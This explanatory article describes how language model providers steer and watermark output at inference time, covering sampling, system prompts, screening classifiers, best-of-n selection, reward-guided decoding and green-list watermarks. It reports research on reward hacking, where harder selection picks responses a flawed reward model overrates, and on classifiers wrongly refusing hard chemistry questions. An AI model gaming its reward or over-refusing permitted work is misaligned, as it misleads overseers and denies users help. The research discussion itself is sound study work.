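# Aligning and watermarking language model output at inference time

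## How a deployed model produces text, and where a provider can step in

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one small piece at a time. For each piece, the model computes the probability of every possible continuation, and ordinary software then picks one, partly at random. Training determines the probabilities in advance, but the software makes its picks while someone is using the model, which engineers call inference time. The company that runs the model controls how the software picks.

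Providers use that control for two purposes. Inference-time alignment makes responses more helpful, truthful and safe without retraining the model. Watermarking leaves a statistical pattern in the text that someone with a secret key can use to test whether the model probably wrote it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the method Google was already using to watermark Gemini's responses. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's responses in 2026. In October of that year, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, starting in Europe, where the law now requires providers to mark generated text (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*).

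### From scores to words

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more, according to Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the paper behind much of the later work on text watermarks. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and puts out one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A formula named softmax turns the logits $l_k$ into probabilities $p_k$:

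$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of an unfinished sentence, "The weather today was cold and…", which could plausibly continue with "grey" or "overcast" but is unlikely to continue with "sugary". Suppose these are the only three candidates and their logits are 2, 1.5 and −2 (invented numbers). The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 4.48 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum, 12.01, gives "grey" a probability of 61.5%, "overcast" 37.3% and "sugary" 1.1%.

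Before a token is chosen, the provider, or a customer using the API, can adjust the token probabilities. The temperature $T$ divides every logit before softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the differences between logits and so favours the most likely token, while a temperature above 1 narrows them.

| Temperature | "grey" | "overcast" | "sugary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.02% |
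| 1 | 61.5% | 37.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 40.7% | 7.1% |

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p. At temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 removes "sugary". Top-p with p = 0.9 does too, because "grey" alone falls short of 90% but "grey" and "overcast" together exceed it. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which gives 62.2% for "grey" and 37.8% for "overcast". With p = 0.6, only "grey" would remain, so the software would always choose it.

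The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It returns "grey" if the number is below 0.622 and "overcast" otherwise, so a draw of 0.70 gives "overcast". The software adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure until the model produces a token that marks the end or the response reaches a maximum length. Some systems skip the draw and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Most systems use the draw, and the source of the random number makes no difference to an ordinary reader.

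### How open a choice is

In the weather sentence the draw matters. After "2 + 2 =", another of Anthropic's examples, it hardly does, since "4" takes nearly all the probability. Entropy puts a number on this difference:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has exactly one bit. The choice among the three weather words at temperature 1, before any trimming, has 1.03 bits. If "4" has a probability of 99.9% as the answer to a sum and one other token has the rest, the entropy is about 0.011 bits, so about ninety such sums together have as much entropy as the one weather word. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the weather example to 0.84 bits, and raising it to 2 increases it to 1.29 bits.

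Low-entropy text is hard to watermark for two reasons, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". A person and a machine would both finish that sentence the same way, so the words give no evidence of who wrote them. A watermark that forced a different ending would also spoil the text. The same is true of much computer code and exact facts. A long essay usually has enough places where several words would fit to carry a watermark despite its predictable passages, but a short factual answer may not.

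Sampling settings can also narrow the choice of tokens. Dathathri and colleagues apply their watermark after temperature, top-k and top-p, and it needs some entropy to remain at that point. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that on several older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes any of these three settings from its default. A very low temperature would weaken any watermark of this kind, so it can't fully explain a warning that does not cover the newer models.

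### What alignment training does to the probabilities

In the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict text of all sorts. At the end of this phase, it spreads probability fairly widely across possible next tokens. Developers then train it further on instructions and on human judgements of its answers, so that it helps with what people ask and declines what it should. This alignment training changes the logits and greatly narrows the choice of next token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing in Llama models, whose weights Meta has published. They converted the average entropy per token into an effective number of plausible next tokens (about two in the weather example) and compared the models before and after alignment training. The number fell by a factor of two to five overall, and at the very start of a reply it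 could fall from 12 to 1.2.

Aligned models are commonly observed to react little to their sampling settings. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that top-p has almost nothing to cut when a model has 1.2 plausible openings. They suspect that much of this narrowing of choices comes from the first few tokens. When they started an unaligned model with an opening in the aligned style, such as "Sure", its range of choices also shrank quickly.

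Providers still step in at inference time partly because training makes bad responses improbable, not impossible. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, and a large service makes an enormous number of draws. If one reply in a million goes badly wrong, a provider that sends a hundred million replies a day sends a hundred bad ones. Tail-cutting helps with single odd tokens, but a harmful reply can consist entirely of likely ones. Stepping in at inference time is also more convenient than retraining, which is slow and expensive and changes the model for everybody. The sampling software sits outside the model, and the provider can alter it at any time. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, asked why Anthropic did not limit Claude's watermark to users in the EU, since the technique needs no retraining. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit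 the mark by region.

A provider can step in at three points. It can raise or lower some logits before softmax, replace the random number used for sampling with its own, or generate several responses, score them and send only the best. Alignment methods mostly change the logits or choose among finished responses, while watermarks mostly change the logits or the random number.

### What a watermark is, and what it is not

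A text watermark of the kind now in service is a pattern in the model's choice of tokens, with no hidden characters or odd spacing. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily report by 樊 (2026), the first author on the paper about textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, explained the idea with two words. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue "The weather today is very" with "warm" or "cold". With half of all possible keys, the watermark raises the probability of "warm" to 70%, and with the other half it lowers it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the two words remain equally likely. A reader sees an unremarkable sentence either way, but somebody with the key can work out which word it favoured. Across a hundred independent choices like this one, marked text would contain about 70 favoured words, while unmarked text would contain about 50, give or take five. Where the model has no real choice,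 the watermark has no room to shift the probabilities. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) lists the weak signal in low-entropy tokens among the problems that shaped the recent designs.

People often lump watermarks together with three other ways of tracing AI text, each of which works quite differently.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the content and the provider's digital signature, usually in the C2PA format. When present, it is close to conclusive, regardless of the text's length. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the European Commission, rates it the most accurate method when the metadata is present. But any edit to the text breaks the match with the fingerprint, copying and pasting the text leaves the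 metadata behind, and attaching it to short chat messages is impractical. OpenAI says that uploads, file format changes and screenshots can also remove it. A watermark is weaker evidence but survives copying, because it is in the words themselves.

In logging, the provider keeps a copy of everything its model writes and searches the archive for close matches when someone submits a passage. The provider sets the threshold for a match so that few human texts cross it. Logging requires no change to the output, but it does require a permanent record of every user's conversations, which Puccetti finds hard to reconcile with the right to erasure in European data protection law.

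Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero look for an AI style. Some are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. Others measure the probability a language model assigns to a passage, on the theory that machine text gets a higher probability. Both kinds have the great advantage of working without a key or the provider's cooperation. They can also be wrong about a person for reasons unrelated to AI. Dathathri and colleagues point to higher rates of false accusation for some groups, including non-native speakers, and expect the differences in style between human and machine text to fade as models improve. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" as one current giveaway. A human writer may also use the word often, but could match a keyed pattern only by chance, and a statistician can calculate how unlikely that is.

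### Why anyone wants text marked

Early in 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues listed the harms as election manipulation and scams run through automated social media accounts, fake news, and cheating on essays and programming assignments. They also worried about synthetic text accumulating on the web and entering the training data of later models, because they considered it often inferior to human writing. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) adds that people who cannot tell whether a person or a machine is addressing them may suffer emotional and cognitive confusion, even when no one intends harm.

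Watermarks suit some of these uses better than others. Filtering training data looks easiest, because most people who post AI text have no motive to remove the mark and a developer can tolerate some misses. Undisclosed AI text is harder, because a student who wants to hide the source can rewrite it. Deception at scale is hardest, because a campaign's organisers can choose a model that carries no watermark. Watermarking mainly keeps them from using the marked services in the ordinary way, which helps, but much less than the phrase "detecting AI propaganda" suggests.

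In every case the mark is evidence only of a text's origin, not of whether it is true or harmless, and false text written by a machine may carry no mark. Even the evidence of origin needs careful interpretation. When Anthropic announced its plans, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude only to tidy, translate or format their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. Anthropic's reply two days later confirmed half of this warning. Light proofreading leaves nearly all of the person's words unchanged, so there may be too little of Claude's text for the mark to be detectable. In a translation, however, Claude chooses every word, so the full mark is present even though the ideas are entirely the author's.

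### One set of choices for two purposes

Entropy measures how open a choice is, regardless of how much depends on it. Anthropic describes the choices that its watermark uses as "low-stakes", which is true of the choice between "grey" and "overcast". But an aligned model might respond to a borderline request by opening with a refusal 55% of the time and with an answer 45% of the time. The entropy of that choice is 0.99 bits, almost the same as for "grey" and "overcast", so a watermarking rule that works only from the probabilities treats the two choices alike. Since the choice between refusing and answering determines whether the user gets help, a watermark can affect how a model behaves as well as how it words things.

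Alignment also affects watermarking. Dathathri and colleagues note that training on human feedback can reduce the entropy of a model's output, which leaves less randomness for their watermark to use. Any steering at inference time that makes responses more predictable has the same effect. Alignment and watermarking both act on the same token choices, so a provider that wants both has to work within the entropy that remains.

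## Steering a model's responses without retraining it

Providers have four main ways to steer a model after training. They can put instructions before the conversation, screen the text with a second model, generate several responses and send the best one, or change token probabilities as the model generates text. Anyone who can send text to a model can use the first method, but the last requires control of the sampling software.

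### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the software places before the user's first message, such as "Answer questions about our bank's accounts. Do not give investment advice." The model computes its logits from this text along with the rest of the conversation, so the instructions shift the probabilities of everything that follows. Processing the extra tokens adds only a small delay, and a customer using the API can rewrite the instructions in minutes.

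Prompts give the provider no way to set how strongly the instructions work. *PREADD* (2023) controls generated text by treating a prompt's effect as a correction that can be scaled. For each token, the correction is the log-probability with the instructions minus the log-probability without them. If the instructions raise a token's probability from 30% to 45%, they multiply it by 1.5. Doubling the correction multiplies the original probability by 1.5 squared, or 2.25, before rescaling. The method requires access to the logits and two sets of probabilities for every token, so it loses much of what made prompts attractive.

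*PREADD* also reports that telling a model not to write a certain kind of text often fails. Models have become much better at following instructions since 2023, so that finding is probably out of date. But Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, object that alignment prompts need intricate engineering and generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. A system prompt is suitable for setting tone, scope and house rules, but it is a weak safeguard against serious harm if the provider has nothing else.

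### Classifiers that screen the text

A screening classifier is a model that scores how likely a message or response is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the response. The user receives all other responses unchanged, so screening can't improve a mediocre answer.

A classifier that works on the text alone needs no access to the model's internals. It delays the response if the software holds the text back until the check is complete. Running the check asynchronously avoids this delay, but the user may read a harmful passage before the provider can act. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner asynchronously to keep delay low, and uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what the reasoner should assess.

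Anthropic uses a system that screens Claude's traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for Claude's output. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

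Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed for screening by splitting it into two stages. A lightweight check screens all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go on to a more computationally intensive one. Because a first-stage flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the first check can tolerate many false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

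In an early version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total drops to about 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure. Building such a probe requires access to the model's internals, so customers with only API access cannot copy this design.

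Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, classifiers normally score live conversations without interfering. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. On a service with a hundred million queries a day, that would be 50,000 refusals, some of them correct. Anthropic puts the extra compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

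Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. That comparison is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop closer to a third. Their intermediate two-stage version refused even fewer, 0.036%. The fall in compute is much larger, with the final version needing only 3.5% of the older design's overhead.

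An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A working chemist would have been wrongly refused far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry knowledge needed to distinguish hard questions from dangerous ones.

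### Best-of-n

Best-of-n improves ordinary responses as well as removing bad ones. The software independently generates n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of responses in which the one people preferred is labelled, so that it learns to score the preferred response higher.

Best-of-n sampling works with any model that can produce more than one response, and a customer can run it through an API without access to the logits. It takes n times the compute of generating one response, plus the compute for scoring. The provider can generate the candidates in parallel but can't show the user the first word until all of them are complete. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) consider that wait intolerable for a long essay.

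Selection also moves the system away from the model's original behaviour. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model produces response $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ the probability that best-of-n returns it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The divergence from the original model is the average, over the responses users receive, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each response. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Developers want a high reward at a low divergence, because a system that stays close to the original model should keep most of that model's other abilities.

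For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by reward, and let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of the best draw at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

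At n = 4 this gives 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats.

Many papers used this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two draws give the same response, which real models can violate. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-4 returns the worse one only if all four draws produce it, which happens one time in 16. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, for any n, while the formula grows without limit.

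The same thing happens with real prompts that allow little variation in the answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" Picking from four nearly identical candidates causes little drift, but it can also bring little improvement. Alignment training narrows a model's range of responses, so best-of-n probably has less varied candidates to choose from with an aligned model than with a raw one.

Beirami and colleagues also bounded the win rate, the probability that the selected response scores higher than a new response from the original model, counting ties as half. Best-of-n uses n draws and the comparison response is one more. Each of these n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is at most n/(n + 1).

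How much best-of-n raises the reward depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the expected maximum of n draws is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for n = 2 and 1.03 for n = 4. Verma and colleagues use a similar calculation when they apply best-of-n to watermarked text.

| n | Divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most | Expected gain in reward (standard deviations) |
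|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 2 candidates to 4 adds 0.47 standard deviations to the expected top score with two extra responses, while going from 16 to 64 adds less than 0.6 with 48 extra. The figures for larger n are also less reliable because they assume that scores are normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted the scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found systematic departures from a normal distribution, particularly at the extremes, where the top score falls when n is large.

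Best-of-n can make a model's responses much safer or slightly less safe, depending on the reward model. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully 1% of the time. If the reward model always ranks harmful answers last, best-of-4 returns one only when all four candidates are harmful, which happens once in a hundred million times. If the reward model always ranks them first, one harmful candidate is enough, and the user gets a harmful answer 3.9% of the time. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any response by at most n, so a small n limits the damage a bad reward model can do.

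A variant of best-of-n draws responses one at a time and stops at the first whose reward reaches a threshold. Beirami and colleagues found that this raises the reward more than best-of-n for the same compute, because easy prompts finish early. But its win rate is lower at the same divergence from the original model. At 0.64 nats, its win rate is about 74%, compared with up to 80% for best-of-4.

### Reward-guided decoding

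Best-of-n discards all but one of the responses it pays for. Reward-guided decoding works on a single response and adjusts the probability of each token before the software draws it. At every step, a scorer estimates a value $V(z)$ for each candidate token $z$: the reward that the finished response can expect if it continues with that token. The new probability is

$$p'(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{V(z)/\beta}}{\sum_i p(i)\,e^{V(i)/\beta}}$$

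where $p(z)$ is the model's own probability and $\beta$ sets how gently to steer. Because of the exponential in softmax, this is the same as adding $V(z)/\beta$ to each token's logit.

In an example with invented numbers, a response begins "Mixing bleach with vinegar is…" and the model gives "fine" a probability of 50%, "dangerous" 30% and "common" 20%. The scorer estimates the final reward for each word at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. Dividing these rewards by β = 0.5 and taking the exponentials gives 1.22, 6.05 and 2.23. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.61, 1.81 and 0.45, which add up to 2.87. Dividing each product by that sum gives the second row of the table.

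| β | "fine" | "dangerous" | "common" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 21.3% | 63.2% | 15.5% | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.05 |

Strong steering nearly guarantees the right word at this position, but it removes almost all the entropy a watermark would need.

Mudgal and colleagues proved that this formula gives the unique solution that maximises a net score, the expected value minus β times the divergence from the original model. In the example with β = 0.5, steering raises the expected value from 0.40 to 0.65 with a divergence of 0.25 nats, giving a net score of 0.53. Always choosing "dangerous" would raise the value to 0.90, but the divergence would be 1.2 nats and the net score only 0.30, lower than the original model's 0.40. The proof does not establish that this is the right trade-off, and most people would accept the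 larger divergence in a warning about toxic gas.

The value of an unfinished response is hard to estimate because the rest has not been written. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate scorer to predict the final reward from the text so far. One way to train it is to have the model write many complete responses, score them with the reward model, and teach the scorer to predict each final score from every earlier point in the text. The scorer must then run once for every token. Training this way also makes its predictions noisy. On held-out pairs of responses, their scorers picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

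*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text instead of using a separate scorer. For each of the k most probable tokens, it adds the language model's output to the reward multiplied by a weight $w$. It then picks the token with the highest total or samples from the totals. This is simpler, but the reward model learned from complete responses, so its score for half a sentence may be a poor predictor of how the sentence will turn out.

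In the main test, on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. Some improvement was almost certain, because the same reward model both steered the output and scored it. A comparison by GPT-4 on 300 prompts is better evidence. ARGS won or tied 64% of the time against greedy decoding, but only 54% against ordinary top-k sampling. Since ties count in its favour, the 54% shows little or no advantage over the sampling method most chatbots already use.

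With ten candidate tokens per step and a smaller language model, generation was moderately slower, taking 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding. Each step needs one pass through the main model and one pass through the reward model per candidate, so using a small reward model limits the extra computation. The method also needs the main model's token probabilities, so in practice only the provider or people running an open model themselves can use it.

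Mudgal and colleagues also found that steering token by token did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. They got much better results by combining it with best-of-n. In this method, blockwise best-of-n, the software generates several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats from there. The user waits for one block instead of the whole response. On a simple test that rewarded longer responses, six candidates per block did as well as 50 complete candidates. For helpfulness and harmlessness, however, blockwise selection still fell short of full best-of-n, and shorter blocks generally did worse.

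The method's main strength is its flexibility. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, a scorer trained for one model also worked on two others without retraining. The researchers could combine scorers and change the balance between them while the model was running, for example to improve helpfulness without making responses longer. Steering also adds to the effects of training. On a model that had already gone through preference training, eight candidates per block achieved about as much as 32 did on the original model.

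### When harder selection makes responses worse

A reward model only approximates what the provider wants, and its errors matter more as selection gets stronger. Suppose one response in a thousand is wrong but gets the reward model's top score. Best-of-4 sampling returns such a response 0.4% of the time. The figure rises to 40% with 512 candidates and almost 100% with 8,192. The average reward also keeps rising, so a provider that watches only the reward would think the system was improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

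*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied over-optimisation in an artificial setting. A "gold standard" reward model took the place of human judges, and the researchers trained proxy reward models on its labels. Optimising against a proxy raised the gold-standard score at first but eventually lowered it. This happened both with best-of-n at inference time and with reinforcement learning during training.

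Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-n on questions with known answers. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them, using four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with ordinary responses from the same model, Phi-3-Mini. The last column shows results for a remedy they call pessimism.

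| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Generating 8,192 responses and choosing the one the reward model scored highest was worse than generating one response when the reward model was the weakest, but this best-of-n method still gave a large gain with the two strongest. The quality of the reward model therefore matters far more than the number of responses.

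Their theory explains the pattern. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from a good response is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $C$ is larger when the model rarely produces good responses, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error. More candidates shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them, but they increase the second. The best n grows only as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so a reward model with a tenth of the error justifies fewer than five times as many candidates.

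Pessimism weights each response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, instead of always returning the top one, so a single unusually high score can't decide the outcome. Huang and colleagues proved that its guaranteed performance does not fall as n grows. In the experiments, they tuned its setting for each task but left best-of-n at 8,192, which favours pessimism, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. Pessimism has a clear advantage when the reward model is bad.

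In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found a steeper fall with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the same OASST reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They too propose a remedy, in which a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Where its prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual and its reward unreliable. Subtracting a penalty for poor predictions from the reward kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 candidates.

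In a more surprising control experiment, they ignored the reward entirely and chose the most typical response. Accuracy at n = 512 was 80.3% on GSM8K and 22.1% on BigBench-Hard. Adding the reward back cut accuracy on BigBench-Hard to 11.0%. With a reward model this poor, much of the remedy's benefit comes from reducing the reward's influence on which response is chosen.

These results also count against using divergence as a safety limit. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because they saw significant signs of overfitting beyond that. But both collapses happened within this limit, since the formula gives at most 5.2 nats for n = 512 and 8.0 for n = 8,192. A system can stay fairly close to the original model on average and still select exactly the responses that the reward model misjudges.

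Recent work has tried to predict when the decline will start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) ties the danger to heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme scores are fairly common. Its method selects aggressively when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) partly corrects both papers, showing that best-of-n can keep improving even with heavy-tailed rewards if correct responses dominate among the highest scores. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that strong reward models still helped at 8,192 candidates.

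A method that penalizes every unusual response will also reject unusually good ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of Best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking, but notes that this variant may be too conservative in practice.

A provider also has to choose n, which is much easier in mathematics than in conversation. With an answer key, it can plot accuracy against n and pick the value where accuracy peaks. For helpfulness or harmlessness, it has only slow, expensive human ratings or another imperfect model. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites tests in which fluent reasoning steps kept a high reward even after researchers had corrupted them, so a second model may well miss the same errors as the first. Without a trustworthy check, a small n is the sensible choice, because each extra response brings the largest gain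 there and rare errors seldom come up.

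## Embedding a watermark by favouring some tokens

Raising the logits of some tokens can watermark a response as well as steer it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues built their 2023 watermark this way.

### How the scheme works

For each new token, the sampling software does four things:

1. It feeds the secret key and the preceding token into a hash function, which returns a random-looking number that is always the same for the same input.
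2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and puts a fixed share of the tokens, γ (gamma), on a green list. The rest go on a red list.
3. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax to the new logits and draws a token as usual.

In the weather example, suppose the key and the word "and" put "overcast" on the green list and "grey" and "sugary" on the red list. With δ = 2, the logit of "overcast" rises from 1.5 to 3.5 and its probability from 37% to 81%. A different key might have put "grey" on the green list instead.

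To test a text, a detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs the key, the hash function and γ, but not the model, the prompt or δ. Someone writing without the key will hit the green list with a share γ of their tokens on average, so the detector asks how far the count $G$ in a text of $T$ tokens exceeds $\gamma T$, measured in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

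With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text of that length contains 130, z is 30/√50 = 4.24. A text of 400 tokens with the same green share has 260, and z is 60/√100 = 6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag texts with z above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

Because z grows with the square root of the length, detecting a weak watermark takes a lot of text. At a green share of 88%, 28 tokens are enough to reach z = 4. It takes 178 tokens at 65% and 1,600 at 55%.

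The formula assumes that every token is independent evidence, which is wrong when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

### Open choices and forced ones

The first version of the scheme banned red tokens outright. This makes the watermark easy to detect, since sixteen tokens with no red ones give z = 4. But the model can't write "Barack Obama" whenever "Obama" is red after "Barack". Adding δ to the green logits instead favours green tokens without banning red ones, and its effect depends on how strongly the model already prefers one token.

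If green tokens have a total probability $g$ before the boost, afterwards they have

$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta} + 1 - g}$$

Adding δ = 2 to the green tokens' logits multiplies their unnormalised probabilities by $e^\delta$, or about 7.39. When many tokens are plausible and the green ones hold half the probability, their share rises to 3.69/4.19, or 88%.

If a token with a probability of 99% is red and the remaining 1% is all green, the boost raises the green tokens' weight from 0.01 to 0.074, and the red token's probability falls to 0.99/1.064, or 93%. If only half of the remainder is green, it falls to 96%. In both cases the model will probably still write the red token. The hash alone determines whether such a near-certain token is red or green, so these tokens add length to the text but hardly any watermark signal.

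Kirchenbauer and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the number of green tokens. They use a measure of openness called spike entropy, which for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 is

$$S = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + 0.76\,p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the model's original probability for each token. The expected green share is at least 0.88 times the average $S$. When one token has all the probability, $S$ is 0.57 and the bound is 50%, the same as for unmarked text. When thousands of tokens are about equally likely, $S$ is close to 1 and the bound is 88%. A choice between two equally likely words falls in between, at about 69% on average, because half the time both words land on the same list and the boost can't separate them.

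"A Watermark for Large Language Models" tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, by having it continue news-like web pages for about 200 tokens. The average spike entropy $S$ was 0.807, so the theoretical lower bound on the average number of green tokens per text was 142. The actual average was 159.5, which gives z = 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of roughly 500 texts. It caught every text in the three quarters with the highest entropy.

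Most of the passages the detector missed were ones that the model had memorised or that followed a template, such as lists of dates and times. In one case the model continued a sports report by reproducing the real article's quotations almost word for word, and z was −1.1 even though the watermark was on throughout. Classifying this text as human-written was in a sense correct, because the quotations came from an article written by a person.

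### How strong to make the boost

A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect, but it also makes the model more likely to pick unlikely tokens. If "sugary" is the only green word of the three weather words, its probability rises from 1.1% to 7.8% with δ = 2 and to 63% with δ = 5. At δ = 5, the model will most likely describe the weather as "cold and sugary".

The table combines this arithmetic with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' measurements for γ = 0.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 5 means that the larger model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

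| δ | Green share in an open choice | A red token at 99% falls to, at worst | Marked texts detected at z = 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | – | 5.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 97% | 76.7% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 93% | 98.4% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 99% | 40% | 99.6% | 9.1 |

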